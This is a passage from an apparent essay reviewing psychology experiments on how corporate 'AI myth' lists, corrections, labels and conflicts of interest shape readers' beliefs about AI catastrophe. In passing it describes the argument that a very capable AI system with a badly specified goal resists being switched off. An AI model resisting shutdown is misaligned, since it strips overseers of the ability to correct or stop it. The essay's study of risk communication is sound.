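The two climate experiments had no group without a correction, so they can compare formats but can't show how much the corrections reduced belief in the myths. In the other two, each person read corrections of myths, such as that alcohol promotes sleep, on four of the five topics and also rated myths on the fifth for comparison. People believed the corrected myths clearly less than the uncorrected ones, whatever the format, even at three weeks. The corrections were about 65 words long, roughly the length of an entry in a company's myth list.

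People saw each of the four topics in a different format, one of which showed only myths, each with its correction. The researchers included this format because a page that mixes myths with facts might confuse people about which is which. Leaving out the facts made no reliable difference to how well the corrections worked. In the experiment with delays, however, it made people doubt true statements on the same topic, which matters for lists made up entirely of myths.

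The order of myth and fact did affect one answer. In the first climate experiment, people estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who had first read the myth that scientists have reached no consensus estimated 77% on average, compared with 89% in the fact-first group and 88% in the fact-only group. This was one question in one experiment, and the online course did not repeat it. Still, the format changed readers' picture of expert opinion while leaving their overall beliefs about the climate much the same. A study that measured only people's beliefs about AI could miss a similar effect.

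### Repetition with a label attached

Repetition may still do harm, even though searches for backfire have failed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read some statements and later judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. The old statements seemed truer by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). This estimate accounts for the field's tendency to overrepresent small studies with striking results.

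The size of the effect depended heavily on what people learned about a statement when they first read it.

| Cue at first reading | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| No sign either way | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Signs that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

The negative number means that people judged repeated statements that had been marked as false less true than new ones, which is the opposite of what the backfire theory predicts. These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies, but the gap between false cues and no cue remained large when Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences.

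Several cues that a statement was false reduced the effect of repetition, including feedback after reading, phrases such as "it is unlikely that", and information that a source was unreliable. Plain labels such as "false" had no reliable effect, but this is based on only five results. A general warning that some statements might be false did not help either, but asking people to judge each statement's truth when they first read it reduced the effect to 0.10.

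The top row of the table also applies to myth lists, because they label their own claims "fact" or "reality". In principle, a reassuring forecast with such a label could gain credibility from both the label and the repetition. The evidence that true cues add an extra boost is weaker than the evidence on false cues, because the boost disappeared under one of the methods Ye and colleagues used to fill in missing data.

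### How long corrected beliefs last

In the second of the 2020 experiments, the bare FALSE mark worked well at first but had almost no effect a week later. People who took the test straight away scored 3.65 on the indirect questions, while those who took it a week later scored 4.99, almost the same as people who had never seen the claims.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues studied this fading in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), using headlines from US fact-checking sites. One false headline said that petrol prices rose 25% in the first half of 2018, when the true figure was 15%. Participants rated each headline, saw corrections, and rated the headlines again straight away. They rated them a third time either a week later (351 people) or a month later (369 people). Some corrections only repeated the false claim and labelled it false, some gave only the true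 version, and the rest showed the false claim followed by the true one.

Corrections that repeated the false claim lowered belief more at first than those that gave only the truth. Belief then rose again in all cases. After both a week and a month, the corrections that showed the false claim and then the true one worked best, which may be partly because people saw them for 16 seconds rather than 8. Even after a month, people believed corrected headlines less than uncorrected ones, whatever the format of the correction.

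Wahlheim and colleagues did find signs of backfire among people who could not confidently remember that a headline had been wrong. In both experiments, these people believed the false headline more than they had at the start when the correction had given only the truth. When the correction had only repeated the false claim with a label, their belief rose after a month but not after a week. These results fit the idea that forgetting the correction is dangerous. But they also raise doubts about the old advice to state only the facts, since facts-only corrections showed the rise most consistently.

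The result is also hard to interpret because people weren't randomly assigned to forget. They may say they don't remember a correction because they find the headline convincing, instead of the other way round.

### The remaining case for backfire

Some psychologists still think that corrections can spread a claim by making it familiar. Schwarz and Jalbert have raised this concern, and Autry and Duarte (2021) tested it experimentally. Autry and Duarte argued that the denials in earlier tests were easy to understand because the claim was already well known or the researchers had stated it before marking it false. A denial might work differently when the reader hasn't met the claim before. For example, a reader told that "the car was not blue" may take more effort to process the sentence and end up remembering a blue car.

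In Autry and Duarte's first experiment, which used a single story, such denials increased reliance on the false detail compared with a text that never mentioned it. The effect was not statistically significant in their second experiment, which used a wider range of stories.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that the denials had sounded odd, since people who hear an irrelevant detail denied may reasonably wonder why anyone brought it up. They wrote short news reports in which the denial concerned something important, such as why a football club had dropped its star player. Among 276 participants tested straight away, the denials did not significantly increase reliance on the false explanation. Among 604 more, half of whom returned after a week, the denials reduced that reliance in the immediate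 test and made no difference in the delayed one.

Their third experiment compared believable denials with suspicious ones, such as a city spokesperson's statement that a stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. When 276 people answered in their own words, the suspicious denials backfired. One participant reasoned that since officials denied it was the arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena". The same people's answers on rating scales showed no backfire. Written answers may exaggerate the effect, because hardly anyone mentions the stadium unprompted, so the score can only rise. Distrust, unlike familiarity, gives readers a reason to change their minds, and it may affect how they read a myth list from a company with a commercial interest.

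Schwarz and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on memory. The myth-and-fact format implies that many people believe the myth, since otherwise nobody would bother to answer it, so readers may conclude that the matter is controversial. That conclusion would be a harmful mistake about vaccines and autism, but it would be correct about AI catastrophe. A myth list that left readers thinking "apparently some serious people worry about this" would have improved their picture of expert opinion, contrary to the writer's intentions.

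### When nobody knows whether the myth is false

In most of these experiments, the myth-and-fact format lowered belief in the claims labeled as myths, at least for a while. A company that publishes a list of AI myths therefore has little reason to fear that the list will frighten its readers. When the list includes AI catastrophe, the greater danger is that the format will persuade people to dismiss a claim that nobody has shown to be false.

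Nearly all the experiments used claims that the researchers knew to be false, such as that alcohol promotes sleep. The researchers could therefore count any drop in belief as an improvement, without checking whether the drop was larger than the reasons in the text could justify. The evidence test requires that check for a contested forecast.

The 2020 experiments by Ecker and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because their readers could not tell the true claims from the false ones unaided. Without a correction, people rated their belief in the false claims at 4.29 out of 10. Another group, about a minute after seeing the claims marked FALSE, rated theirs at 2.37. The marks came with no reasons, but trusting them was sensible, since the researchers had introduced the fact-checker as independent and objective, and a fact-checker can look up facts such as Scotland's national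 animal. If readers treat "myth" in a list about AI the way these participants treated FALSE, they are crediting the writer with knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which no one can look up or knows.

People may be more cautious about forecasts than about trivia. In their review, Ye and colleagues found that repetition made unverifiable statements, such as opinions, seem truer by 0.31 standard deviations, about the same as for false ones. But that estimate rests on only 12 results, and they do not report separately how labels affected unverifiable statements.

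Giving reasons may also make a myth list's effect last longer. In Ecker's second experiment, marks without explanations had lost their effect after a week, whereas the 65-word explanations that Swire-Thompson and colleagues used still lowered belief after three weeks. The comparison is rough because the claims and participants differed, but it suggests that Atkinson's paragraph of arguments would influence readers for longer than a one-line denial. However, Swire-Thompson and colleagues' explanations were all accurate, so the experiments can't show whether the effect of a poor argument, such as Atkinson's appeal to slower progress in chips, would last as long.

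These studies are also limited by their measures. Most asked people to rate a claim on a scale from false to true, so a rating closer to false could mean that people thought the claim was less likely or that they were more certain of their estimate. This difference hardly matters for a claim already known to be false, but for AI catastrophe it determines whether a myth list has failed the confidence test.

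A direct experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show one group Atkinson's whole entry on extinction, a second his arguments without the words "myth" and "reality", a third just the label and the joke about the sandwich, and a control group something unrelated. Immediately afterwards and again a month later, they would ask everyone for a probability of catastrophe, the range they find plausible and a guess at what experts think. If the label and the joke changed people's answers as much as the whole entry did, Atkinson's arguments would have added little. The same test with Salmon's entry on artificial general intelligence would show whether the format also persuades people that a danger is coming.

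## What else does a debunking change?

An experiment that measures only belief in the myth can't show how a correction affects a person's other beliefs. A list that calls killer robots a myth might convince readers of that and still leave them doubting true reports about AI, or believing a fear the list left out. It might also lead them to dismiss a better argument for the same danger. If the writer later has to withdraw the denial, readers may stop trusting the writer on other subjects. Researchers have studied these side effects in political news, climate change and medicine, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

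### Doubt about true statements

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common ways of fighting misinformation also make people doubt what is true. The 6,127 participants lived in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most saw a mock Facebook page with two posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale.

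In the US, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points, but also lowered ratings of true ones by 0.11. Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself lowered ratings of false statements by 0.37 and had no significant effect on ratings of true ones. In Poland, fact-checks about the claim lowered ratings of true statements by 0.16, while those about the speaker had no significant effect on them. These conflicting results make it hard to say which style of correction is safer.

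Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of true and false statements people read next. In the US data on fact-checks about the speaker, belief in false statements fell about three times as much as belief in true ones. If doubting a true statement is as bad as believing a false one, someone who reads more than about three true statements for every false one would lose more than they gain. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

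There are good reasons not to overstate this. Both kinds of fact-check still improved Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the benefits. *Author Correction* (2024) also declared competing interests that the original article had not, namely funding from Meta and one author's commercial affiliation.

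In an experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, a page of nothing but myths made people doubt true statements on the same topic, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Facebook posts. Someone who has just read ten AI myths might be quicker to dismiss METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, which happened but sounds like science fiction. That extra doubt would fail the evidence test, because the list contains no evidence about whether the attack took place. But if the doubt fades within a week, it can only affect how people judge what they read in the meantime.

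### The fears a list leaves out

Unlabelled claims can also gain credibility. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argue that when some false headlines carry a warning, people may infer that headlines without one have been checked and found true.

Treating a missing warning as evidence of truth can be reasonable, as a simple version of their model shows. Suppose a reader thinks that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines and misjudge a share *e* of those. A true headline gets no warning with probability 1 − *ce*, and a false one with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). The first probability is higher if the fact-checkers are right more often than not, so a missing warning is then evidence of truth. With *c* at one half and *e* at one tenth, a missing warning multiplies the odds that the headline is true by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. A reader who started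 at 50% should move to about 63%, or to just 52% if they think fact-checkers examine only a tenth of headlines. The inference becomes a distortion when readers overestimate the share of headlines that fact-checkers examine.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, and some saw a small "disputed" tag on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered belief in a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Belief in false headlines without a tag rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and belief in true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. The changes were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

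In the second experiment, which used a large red "FALSE" stamp, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps at all | Only "FALSE" stamps in use | Both stamps in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
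| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp, 38% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. With both stamps, 16% thought so, and the implied truth effect disappeared. The researchers had told everyone that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. That figure, which readers of ordinary news don't have, probably encouraged participants to infer that unstamped headlines had passed.

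Labels reduce belief and sharing for each labelled headline by more than they increase them for each unlabelled one, so the overall effect depends on what share of false headlines are labelled. Based on the first experiment's figures, labels would raise average belief in false headlines if they covered fewer than about a quarter of them. In the second experiment, labels would raise average sharing if they covered fewer than roughly a third.

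Pennycook and colleagues expect the same effect when companies can answer only some of the misleading claims about their products. An AI myth list is a case of this, since it labels six or ten claims and omits hundreds. Its "fact" labels don't remove the ambiguity, because they mark the writer's replies, not the omitted claims. How readers interpret an omission should depend on whether they think the writer would have included the claim if it were a myth. They have little reason to think so about an obscure worry, but they have more reason with extinction, which is a famous one. Its absence from Adebayo's list for HubSpot could lead a few readers to think that the company couldn't honestly call it a myth. An unmentioned comforting belief, such as that engineers can always switch off a dangerous system, could gain credibility in the same way.

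Hoes and colleagues found that true statements lost credibility, whereas Pennycook and colleagues found that unlabelled headlines, true or false, gained it. The design of the experiments may explain the difference. In Pennycook's, people saw labelled and unlabelled headlines in one series, so they could assume the same fact-checkers had checked both. In Hoes's, people rated the statements in a questionnaire after seeing the posts, so they had less reason to assume anyone had checked them. If that is right, a myth list could make other claims about AI more or less believable, depending on whether people think the writer has considered them.

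### From evil robots to badly specified goals

Many myth lists rebut a weak version of the case for catastrophe, which may inoculate readers against the strong version. The idea of inoculating people against arguments goes back to a 1961 paper by the psychologists McGuire and Papageorgis. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) cites that paper as evidence that meeting an argument together with its refutation helps protect a belief from later attack. The same process can protect a false belief.

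Suppose a list gives the myth as "Robots will become evil" and replies that machines have no feelings and so cannot hate anyone. Some weeks later, the reader comes across the argument that Swoboda and colleagues describe, in which a very capable system has a badly specified goal and resists being switched off. The list's reply may be correct, but it doesn't address this argument, which doesn't depend on the system hating anyone.

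A reader could still reject it because of that reply. Both arguments end with machines killing people, and someone who remembers that ending as a myth may never consider the premises. Words like "goal" and "resist" also suggest feelings, so "machines have no feelings" can seem like an answer, even though a chess program plays to win without having any. If the list also blamed the fear on films, as Atkinson does, the reader may assume that anyone who raises it got it from films.

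As a made-up example, suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, with one percentage point from machines that turn malicious and four from capable machines with badly specified goals. Completely rebutting the malicious-machine scenario would justify lowering the estimate to about 4%. If the reader lowers it to 1% instead, the rebuttal justifies only one of the four points lost, and the other three are distortion.

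This is an inference about AI, and experiments in other fields give it only partial support. In the first experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017), news articles that gave a false impression of balance lowered people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree. The paper concludes overall that exposing misleading techniques of argument reduces their influence. But inoculating people before they read those articles made no detectable difference, on average, to their estimates of scientific agreement, while telling them about the agreement beforehand made a clear difference. So even a rebuttal designed to protect people against the next argument doesn't always do so, and a company's joke about robots may well protect them less.

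The implied truth effect would also work against inoculation here. If a list rejects evil robots by name and doesn't mention badly specified goals, an attentive reader might conclude that the argument about goals hasn't been refuted. The Future of Life Institute's page dismisses evil robots and also presents the stronger argument about goals, which readers should find easier to understand after seeing the weak one rejected. An experiment could test which effect is stronger among readers of industry lists by having people read either a rebuttal of evil robots or something unrelated, then judge the argument about goals.

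### When the writer has to take it back

A writer who calls an open question a myth also risks their own reputation. *Manufacturing Consensus* (Mills, 2021) describes how, for more than a year, people heard that scientists agreed COVID-19 had a natural origin and that talk of a laboratory leak in Wuhan amounted to a conspiracy theory. Then US intelligence agencies gave President Biden conflicting assessments. Mills argues that the supposed consensus had never existed and that the science was no more settled than before. The public claim of certainty had collapsed without decisive new evidence, and the same could happen to a flat denial of AI catastrophe. However, the essay is a think-tank commentary and can't show how the episode affected trust.

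In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey measured the effect of a similar reversal in April 2020. They showed 1,900 Americans the latest CDC projection of COVID-19 deaths and reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the virus. People who saw the reminder trusted the government less and revised their own estimates less in response to the projection. Since the president's reassurance reduced the influence of the CDC's figures, a company's past dismissals could similarly make people slower to believe a warning from a government testing agency.

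Gretton and colleagues note that the comparison group in that experiment read neutral statements, so the loss of trust might have come from Trump's original claims seeming wrong rather than from the change of position. In their own main test, they gave 1,399 Americans closely matched passages that presented COVID-19 guidance either as consistent or as having changed. People who read that it had changed rated public health authorities as less trustworthy (4.80 versus 5.17 on a seven-point scale) and less expert (4.91 versus 5.30). Both differences disappeared when people first read a 98-word explanation that good guidance changes as evidence improves. But among people who read about consistent guidance, those who had read the explanation rated the authorities' expertise lower than those who hadn't.

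Changing one's advice doesn't always damage trust. In *Shifting medical guidelines*, Lyons, Merola and Reifler gave 1,263 people in the UK either the familiar advice to finish a course of antibiotics or new advice to stop when they felt better. The new advice shifted beliefs by 16% of the scale and left the credibility of doctors and medical researchers intact. But people's intention to follow other medical guidelines fell by 6% of the scale, even though they had read nothing about those guidelines. A caveat that medical evidence changes over time had no effect, unlike the explanation that Gretton's team used.

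An experiment on failed predictions is closer to the case of AI. In one study in Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, 1,707 Germans read ten real statements by prominent scientists about COVID-19, many of them about how the pandemic would develop. One group read a set in which eight statements had turned out correct, and the other read a set with only two. In a smaller pretest, people who read the mostly wrong set trusted scientists less, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Yet in the main study, those who read the mostly wrong set were no less willing to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. The researchers suspected that the errors had also made the pandemic more frightening, which may have offset the loss of trust. Someone who sees experts or companies retreat from a confident denial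 about AI might also trust them less and worry more about the technology.

Some loss of trust is justified when a think tank withdraws a "myth" label. Suppose careful think tanks have to withdraw one in twenty of these labels and careless ones have to withdraw half. A reader who was 80% sure that a think tank was careful should be only about 29% sure after a single withdrawal. If the think tank had called the claim "unlikely" instead, a later revision would be much weaker evidence of carelessness, because careful forecasters often revise their estimates. The loss of trust becomes a distortion when people also discount the CDC's figures or unrelated medical advice.

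A writer who admits uncertainty from the start need not lose much trust. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants, which found that people trusted scientists more if they saw them as intellectually humble. But the uncertainty has to match the evidence. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports an experiment with the CDC's revised web page on vaccines, which states that studies "have not ruled out" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. People who read that wording trusted the CDC less and judged vaccines riskier. Each group read only one version of the page, so the experiment tested the effect of the new wording, not of seeing the CDC change its position.

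In both the Rafkin and Gretton experiments, the message changed from less danger to more, as it would if Atkinson withdrew his line about the sandwich. A writer such as Salmon, who states that artificial general intelligence will "eventually be with us", could one day have to revise the message in the other direction. Gretton and colleagues suggest that people may forgive that more readily, because an excessive early warning can look like caution, but their experiments didn't test this.

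## Do people discount a source that profits from its message?

When Algolia tells customers that AI won't take over the world, it has a conflict of interest. Readers who know this should give the reassurance less weight than if it came from someone with nothing to sell. Experiments since the 1950s show that people do take the source into account, though not always enough, and they can't if they don't know who the source is. Almost all of this evidence comes from politics, medicine and products such as alcohol and sugary drinks. The direct evidence on AI is mostly polls about whom people trust.

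### How much discount is rational

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and the company selling it says it is safe. How far the reader's estimate should fall depends on how often the company would say this about a safe system and how often it would say it about a dangerous one. Suppose it would call 95% of safe systems safe, and 80% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be safe, and the company would call 855 of them safe. It would also call 80 of the 100 dangerous ones safe. So 80 of its 935 reassurances would be wrong, and the reader's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 8.6%.

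An independent assessor might also call 95% of safe systems safe, but call only 20% of dangerous ones safe. The assessor's reassurance should lower the estimated probability that a system is dangerous to about 2.3%.

The table also includes an advocacy group that is as eager to warn as the company is to reassure. The group calls dangerous systems dangerous 95% of the time and safe ones dangerous 80% of the time.

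| Source | Estimate after "it is safe" | Estimate after "it is dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 8.6% | 31% |
| Independent assessor | 2.3% | 64% |
| Advocacy group | 2.7% | 12% |

In this model, a source is most informative when it speaks against its own interest. A company's warning should triple the reader's estimate, and an advocacy group's reassurance should lower it almost as much as the assessor's would. The tripling assumes that the company gains nothing by warning people, which some critics of AI companies dispute.

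Discounting a message is different from believing the opposite. If a company would call its system safe no matter what, its reassurance contains no information and the reader's estimate should stay at 10%. A denial should raise the estimate only if the company is more likely to issue one when there is a danger. For example, if it would deny a danger 30% of the time when there was none and 60% of the time when there was one, a denial should raise the estimate to about 18%. The participants who suspected the stadium because a city spokesperson had cleared it reasoned this way.

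Counting sources can also mislead, because companies in one industry have similar incentives and often repeat each other's arguments. A tenth company's reassurance may therefore add almost nothing to the first. If ten companies each reached their own verdict, with the same percentages as above, their reassurances should lower the estimate to about 2%.

Nobody can measure these percentages for AI catastrophe. Independence probably also matters less than in the example, because an honest source is much more useful than a self-interested one only when it knows the answer. Suppose an honest, well-informed expert would say "safe" 70% of the time if no catastrophe were coming and 50% of the time if one were. That expert's reassurance should lower a 10% estimate to about 7.4%, close to the company's 8.6%.

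All of this applies to claims made without reasons. If a writer gives reasons that readers can check, those reasons should mostly determine whether readers believe the claim. Who funds ITIF doesn't change how good Atkinson's argument about the slowdown in chips is. But the writer's interests still matter for what readers can't check, such as which facts the writer left out.

### Arguing against one's own interest

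People give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read the views of either a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker prosecutors, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

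*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, 1978) studied how people explain a speaker's position. Participants read a politician's speech about a company that was polluting a river, after learning something that led them to expect him to side with business or with the environment. Some learned about his background, which suggested that he might know only one side of the issue (knowledge bias). Others learned about his audience's opinions, which suggested that he might say things he didn't believe (reporting bias). When he said the opposite of what participants expected, they thought he was less biased and were more persuaded. When he told his audience what it wanted to hear, they doubted his sincerity.

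Both biases are plausible in the AI industry. An engineer may sincerely believe that AI is safe, partly because people who disagree are less likely to take the job. A press officer may reassure the public despite private doubts. In the model above, either bias brings the two percentages closer together, so readers should discount reassurances from both. People who look only for signs of lying will trust the sincere engineer too much.

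These experiments show that people discount in the right direction, but not whether they discount by the right amount. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) came closer to testing this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and independently varied each trial's rigour and whether the summary named a drug company, a public agency or no funder. Doctors had less confidence in the trials funded by drug companies and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, but they marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. Some discount makes sense, since a company can leave unfavourable trials unpublished. But a rigorous design leaves a funder less room to influence the result, so the discount should have been smaller for the best trials. If readers treat AI companies the same way, they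 may reject good evidence about safety along with empty reassurance.

### Trustworthiness counts for more than expertise

An AI company usually knows more about its own systems than outsiders do, but it also has more reason to distort the truth. Two studies suggest that readers respond mainly to that motive. In *Correcting Erroneous Inferences in Memory* (2013), Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci had people read a story in which a politician seemed to have taken bribes, followed by a correction. The correction reduced reliance on the bribery claim when it came from trustworthy people, but not when it came from experts who were not especially trustworthy.

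In two experiments reported in *Can You Believe It?*, Ullrich Ecker and Luke Antonio (2021) found that a corrector's expertise made no difference to how well a correction worked, while corrections from untrustworthy sources had no effect. Even corrections that participants rated as highly credible did not fully remove the false claim's influence.

The experiments on corrections mostly used neutral or trusted sources. A myth list from a company selling AI may well do less to lower belief in its "myths" when readers know and distrust the company.

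Ignoring expertise is a mistake, though. In the model, a source's two percentages are far apart only if the source is both knowledgeable and honest. A sincere campaigner who knows little about how AI systems work should change readers' minds very little, and so should an honest engineer who has never studied long-term risks. Trust dominated in a story about bribery, probably because the main question was whether someone was covering something up.

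### Five trials of industry messages

Readers in the best-known experiment on real industry messages were not told who wrote them. *Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) reports five online trials, on smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, alcohol during pregnancy, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels and climate change. In each trial, participants read a randomly assigned short text from one of four industry-sponsored organisations or one of four independent ones. They then said whether they were certain that the product increases the risk, uncertain, or certain that it doesn't.

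Across the trials, 3,284 people read an industry text and 3,297 read an independent one. Maani and colleagues found that those who read an industry text had 1.60 times the odds of being uncertain about the risk or wrongly certain there was none (95% interval 1.28 to 1.99). The difference is smaller than that ratio may suggest. If 15% of the people who read independent texts gave one of those answers, about 22% of those who read industry texts would have done so. The blog post *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), which is hostile to the study, puts the shift at about 7% of participants, which would fit this example.

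The effect was largest among people who said they knew little about the subject.

| Self-rated knowledge | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None or slight | 2.24 | 1.61 to 3.12 |
| Moderate | 1.85 | 1.38 to 2.48 |
| Very or extremely good | 1.28 | 1.03 to 1.60 |

People who know little about a topic are less able to question a one-sided text, and most readers of a list of AI myths have probably never studied the arguments about AI catastrophe.

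SPECTRUM (2022), the research group that led the trials, confirms that participants didn't know the source of the statements, so the trials can't show whether people discount industry messages. They also can't show what effect a label would have had, because the industry and independent texts differed in content. In the smoking trial, for example, one industry text said that many factors besides smoking are linked to cancer and that there are "many gaps in knowledge". An independent text from Britain's National Health Service said that smoking causes more than 70% of lung cancers. The second text answers the question participants were about to be asked, whoever wrote it. To isolate the label's effect, the researchers would have had to show the same text under different names, as Kesselheim and colleagues did.

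The trials also had no group that read nothing, so the gap between the two groups could mean that industry texts created doubt, that independent texts removed it, or both.

The blog post *Behold the merchants of doubt!* argues that many of the industry texts were true. One text, from the alcohol charity Drinkaware, listed other risk factors for breast cancer, such as age, height and family history. The post has a point, since these factors are real and the text also mentions alcohol. But other causes are no evidence that alcohol is harmless. If the list made readers less sure that alcohol is linked to breast cancer, it failed the evidence test even if every word was true.

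The blog post is also right about a problem with one of the independent texts, which read "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." The classification reflects how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how many cancers it causes, so the comparison could lead people to think drinking is as dangerous as smoking. The trials couldn't detect that mistake, because anyone who was certain alcohol increases the risk had given the right answer.

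The scoring also makes the results harder to apply to AI catastrophe. The link between smoking and lung cancer is well established, so Maani and colleagues could reasonably count uncertainty as a harm. On AI catastrophe, the evidence supports uncertainty, so a message that turned certainty into doubt would have improved the reader's calibration. Tobacco companies tried to create doubt, whereas Atkinson's entry on extinction makes an open question look settled. The trials do show that short, one-sided texts can leave people with noticeably different levels of certainty, which is what the confidence test measures.

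### When the audience knows that industry is speaking

In another experiment, the audience did know who was speaking. *Competing with big business* (Scully, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) asked 6,000 Australian adults about taxing sugary drinks or alcohol, or about banning their makers from sponsoring sport. Participants first heard a mock radio segment. The control group heard a brief statement that obesity or alcohol was a serious problem, and other groups also heard a public health advocate argue for the policy. About two weeks later, 3,285 of the participants heard a drinks industry spokesperson argue against it.

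Support for the policy fell from 4.87 to 3.79 on a seven-point scale, even though everyone knew the speaker represented the industry. People also thought somewhat better of the industry afterwards. Their agreement with criticisms such as that drinks companies "only care about making a lot of money" fell from 5.47 to 5.06.

Everyone heard the spokesperson, so there was no comparison group to show how much support would have fallen without the interview. But support for related policies the spokesperson was not there to oppose fell by only 0.35 points, which suggests that the interview caused most of the larger drop. The experiment also didn't vary whether the speaker was labeled as an industry representative. The same arguments from a neutral speaker might have lowered support even further, which would mean that people did discount the industry, but not enough to cancel its influence.

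Some of that influence may have been reasonable. The spokesperson argued about government intrusion and personal responsibility, and listeners can weigh those arguments without trusting the speaker's facts. The same is true of AI myth lists that argue against state laws, but less so of Atkinson's forecast that machines will barely be able to make a sandwich, which readers can't easily check.

In the first segment, the advocate warned some participants that the industry would try to persuade them, explained its motives and rebutted its arguments in advance. After the industry interview, their support for the policy was 0.31 points higher than the control group's. Support among people who had heard the advocate's ordinary arguments without the warning was 0.26 points higher than the control group's, and the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. The warning may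 have done somewhat more than the ordinary arguments to preserve people's low opinion of the industry, but it did little more to preserve their support for the policy. Telling people in advance that AI companies have a financial motive might likewise make them more cynical about the companies without changing much else.

### Why disclosure can fail

People may be able to discount only the interests they know about, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that making advisers disclose their interests can backfire. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a better look, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

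Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to push estimates up suggested about $20 if the incentive was secret and about $24 if the researchers disclosed it. Participants who received the advice discounted it more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure raised their own estimates from about $17 to about $18 and left them worse off.

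Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. The people receiving the advice knew it was biased but could not tell by how much. Readers of an AI company's list are in the same position, because they know that the company wants customers, but not whether it would call a dangerous system safe 80% of the time or 40%.

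*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reported that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when people could decide in private. Someone reading a web page alone is unlikely to feel this pressure, but a customer in a sales meeting might.

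Some evidence also favours disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good by leading think tanks to refuse donations that would embarrass them than by changing how readers react. Companies can't avoid a conflict this way, because they will always have an interest in selling their own products.

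People can't take a disclosure into account if they never see it. ITIF lists its donors on a separate page, which few readers of its myth list are likely to visit. Other groups, like the one behind the television commercial about data centres in North Carolina, don't disclose their donors at all. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works on how industries influence science and its use in policy. It found eight industries that do this repeatedly, including tobacco, alcohol and fossil fuels. Their methods include setting up front groups, paying third parties to repeat a position, and funding many voices to create the appearance of scientific consensus. AI companies are not among the eight, and the review doesn't assess how well these methods work on the public.

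In the earlier model, a reader who mistakes a company's front group for an independent assessor lowers a 10% estimate to 2.3%, when knowing the true source would justify lowering it only to 8.6%. The reader reasons correctly, so the error of about six percentage points comes entirely from false information about the source. If several paid sources posed as independent, the error could grow with each one that seemed to agree.

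### When people forget the source

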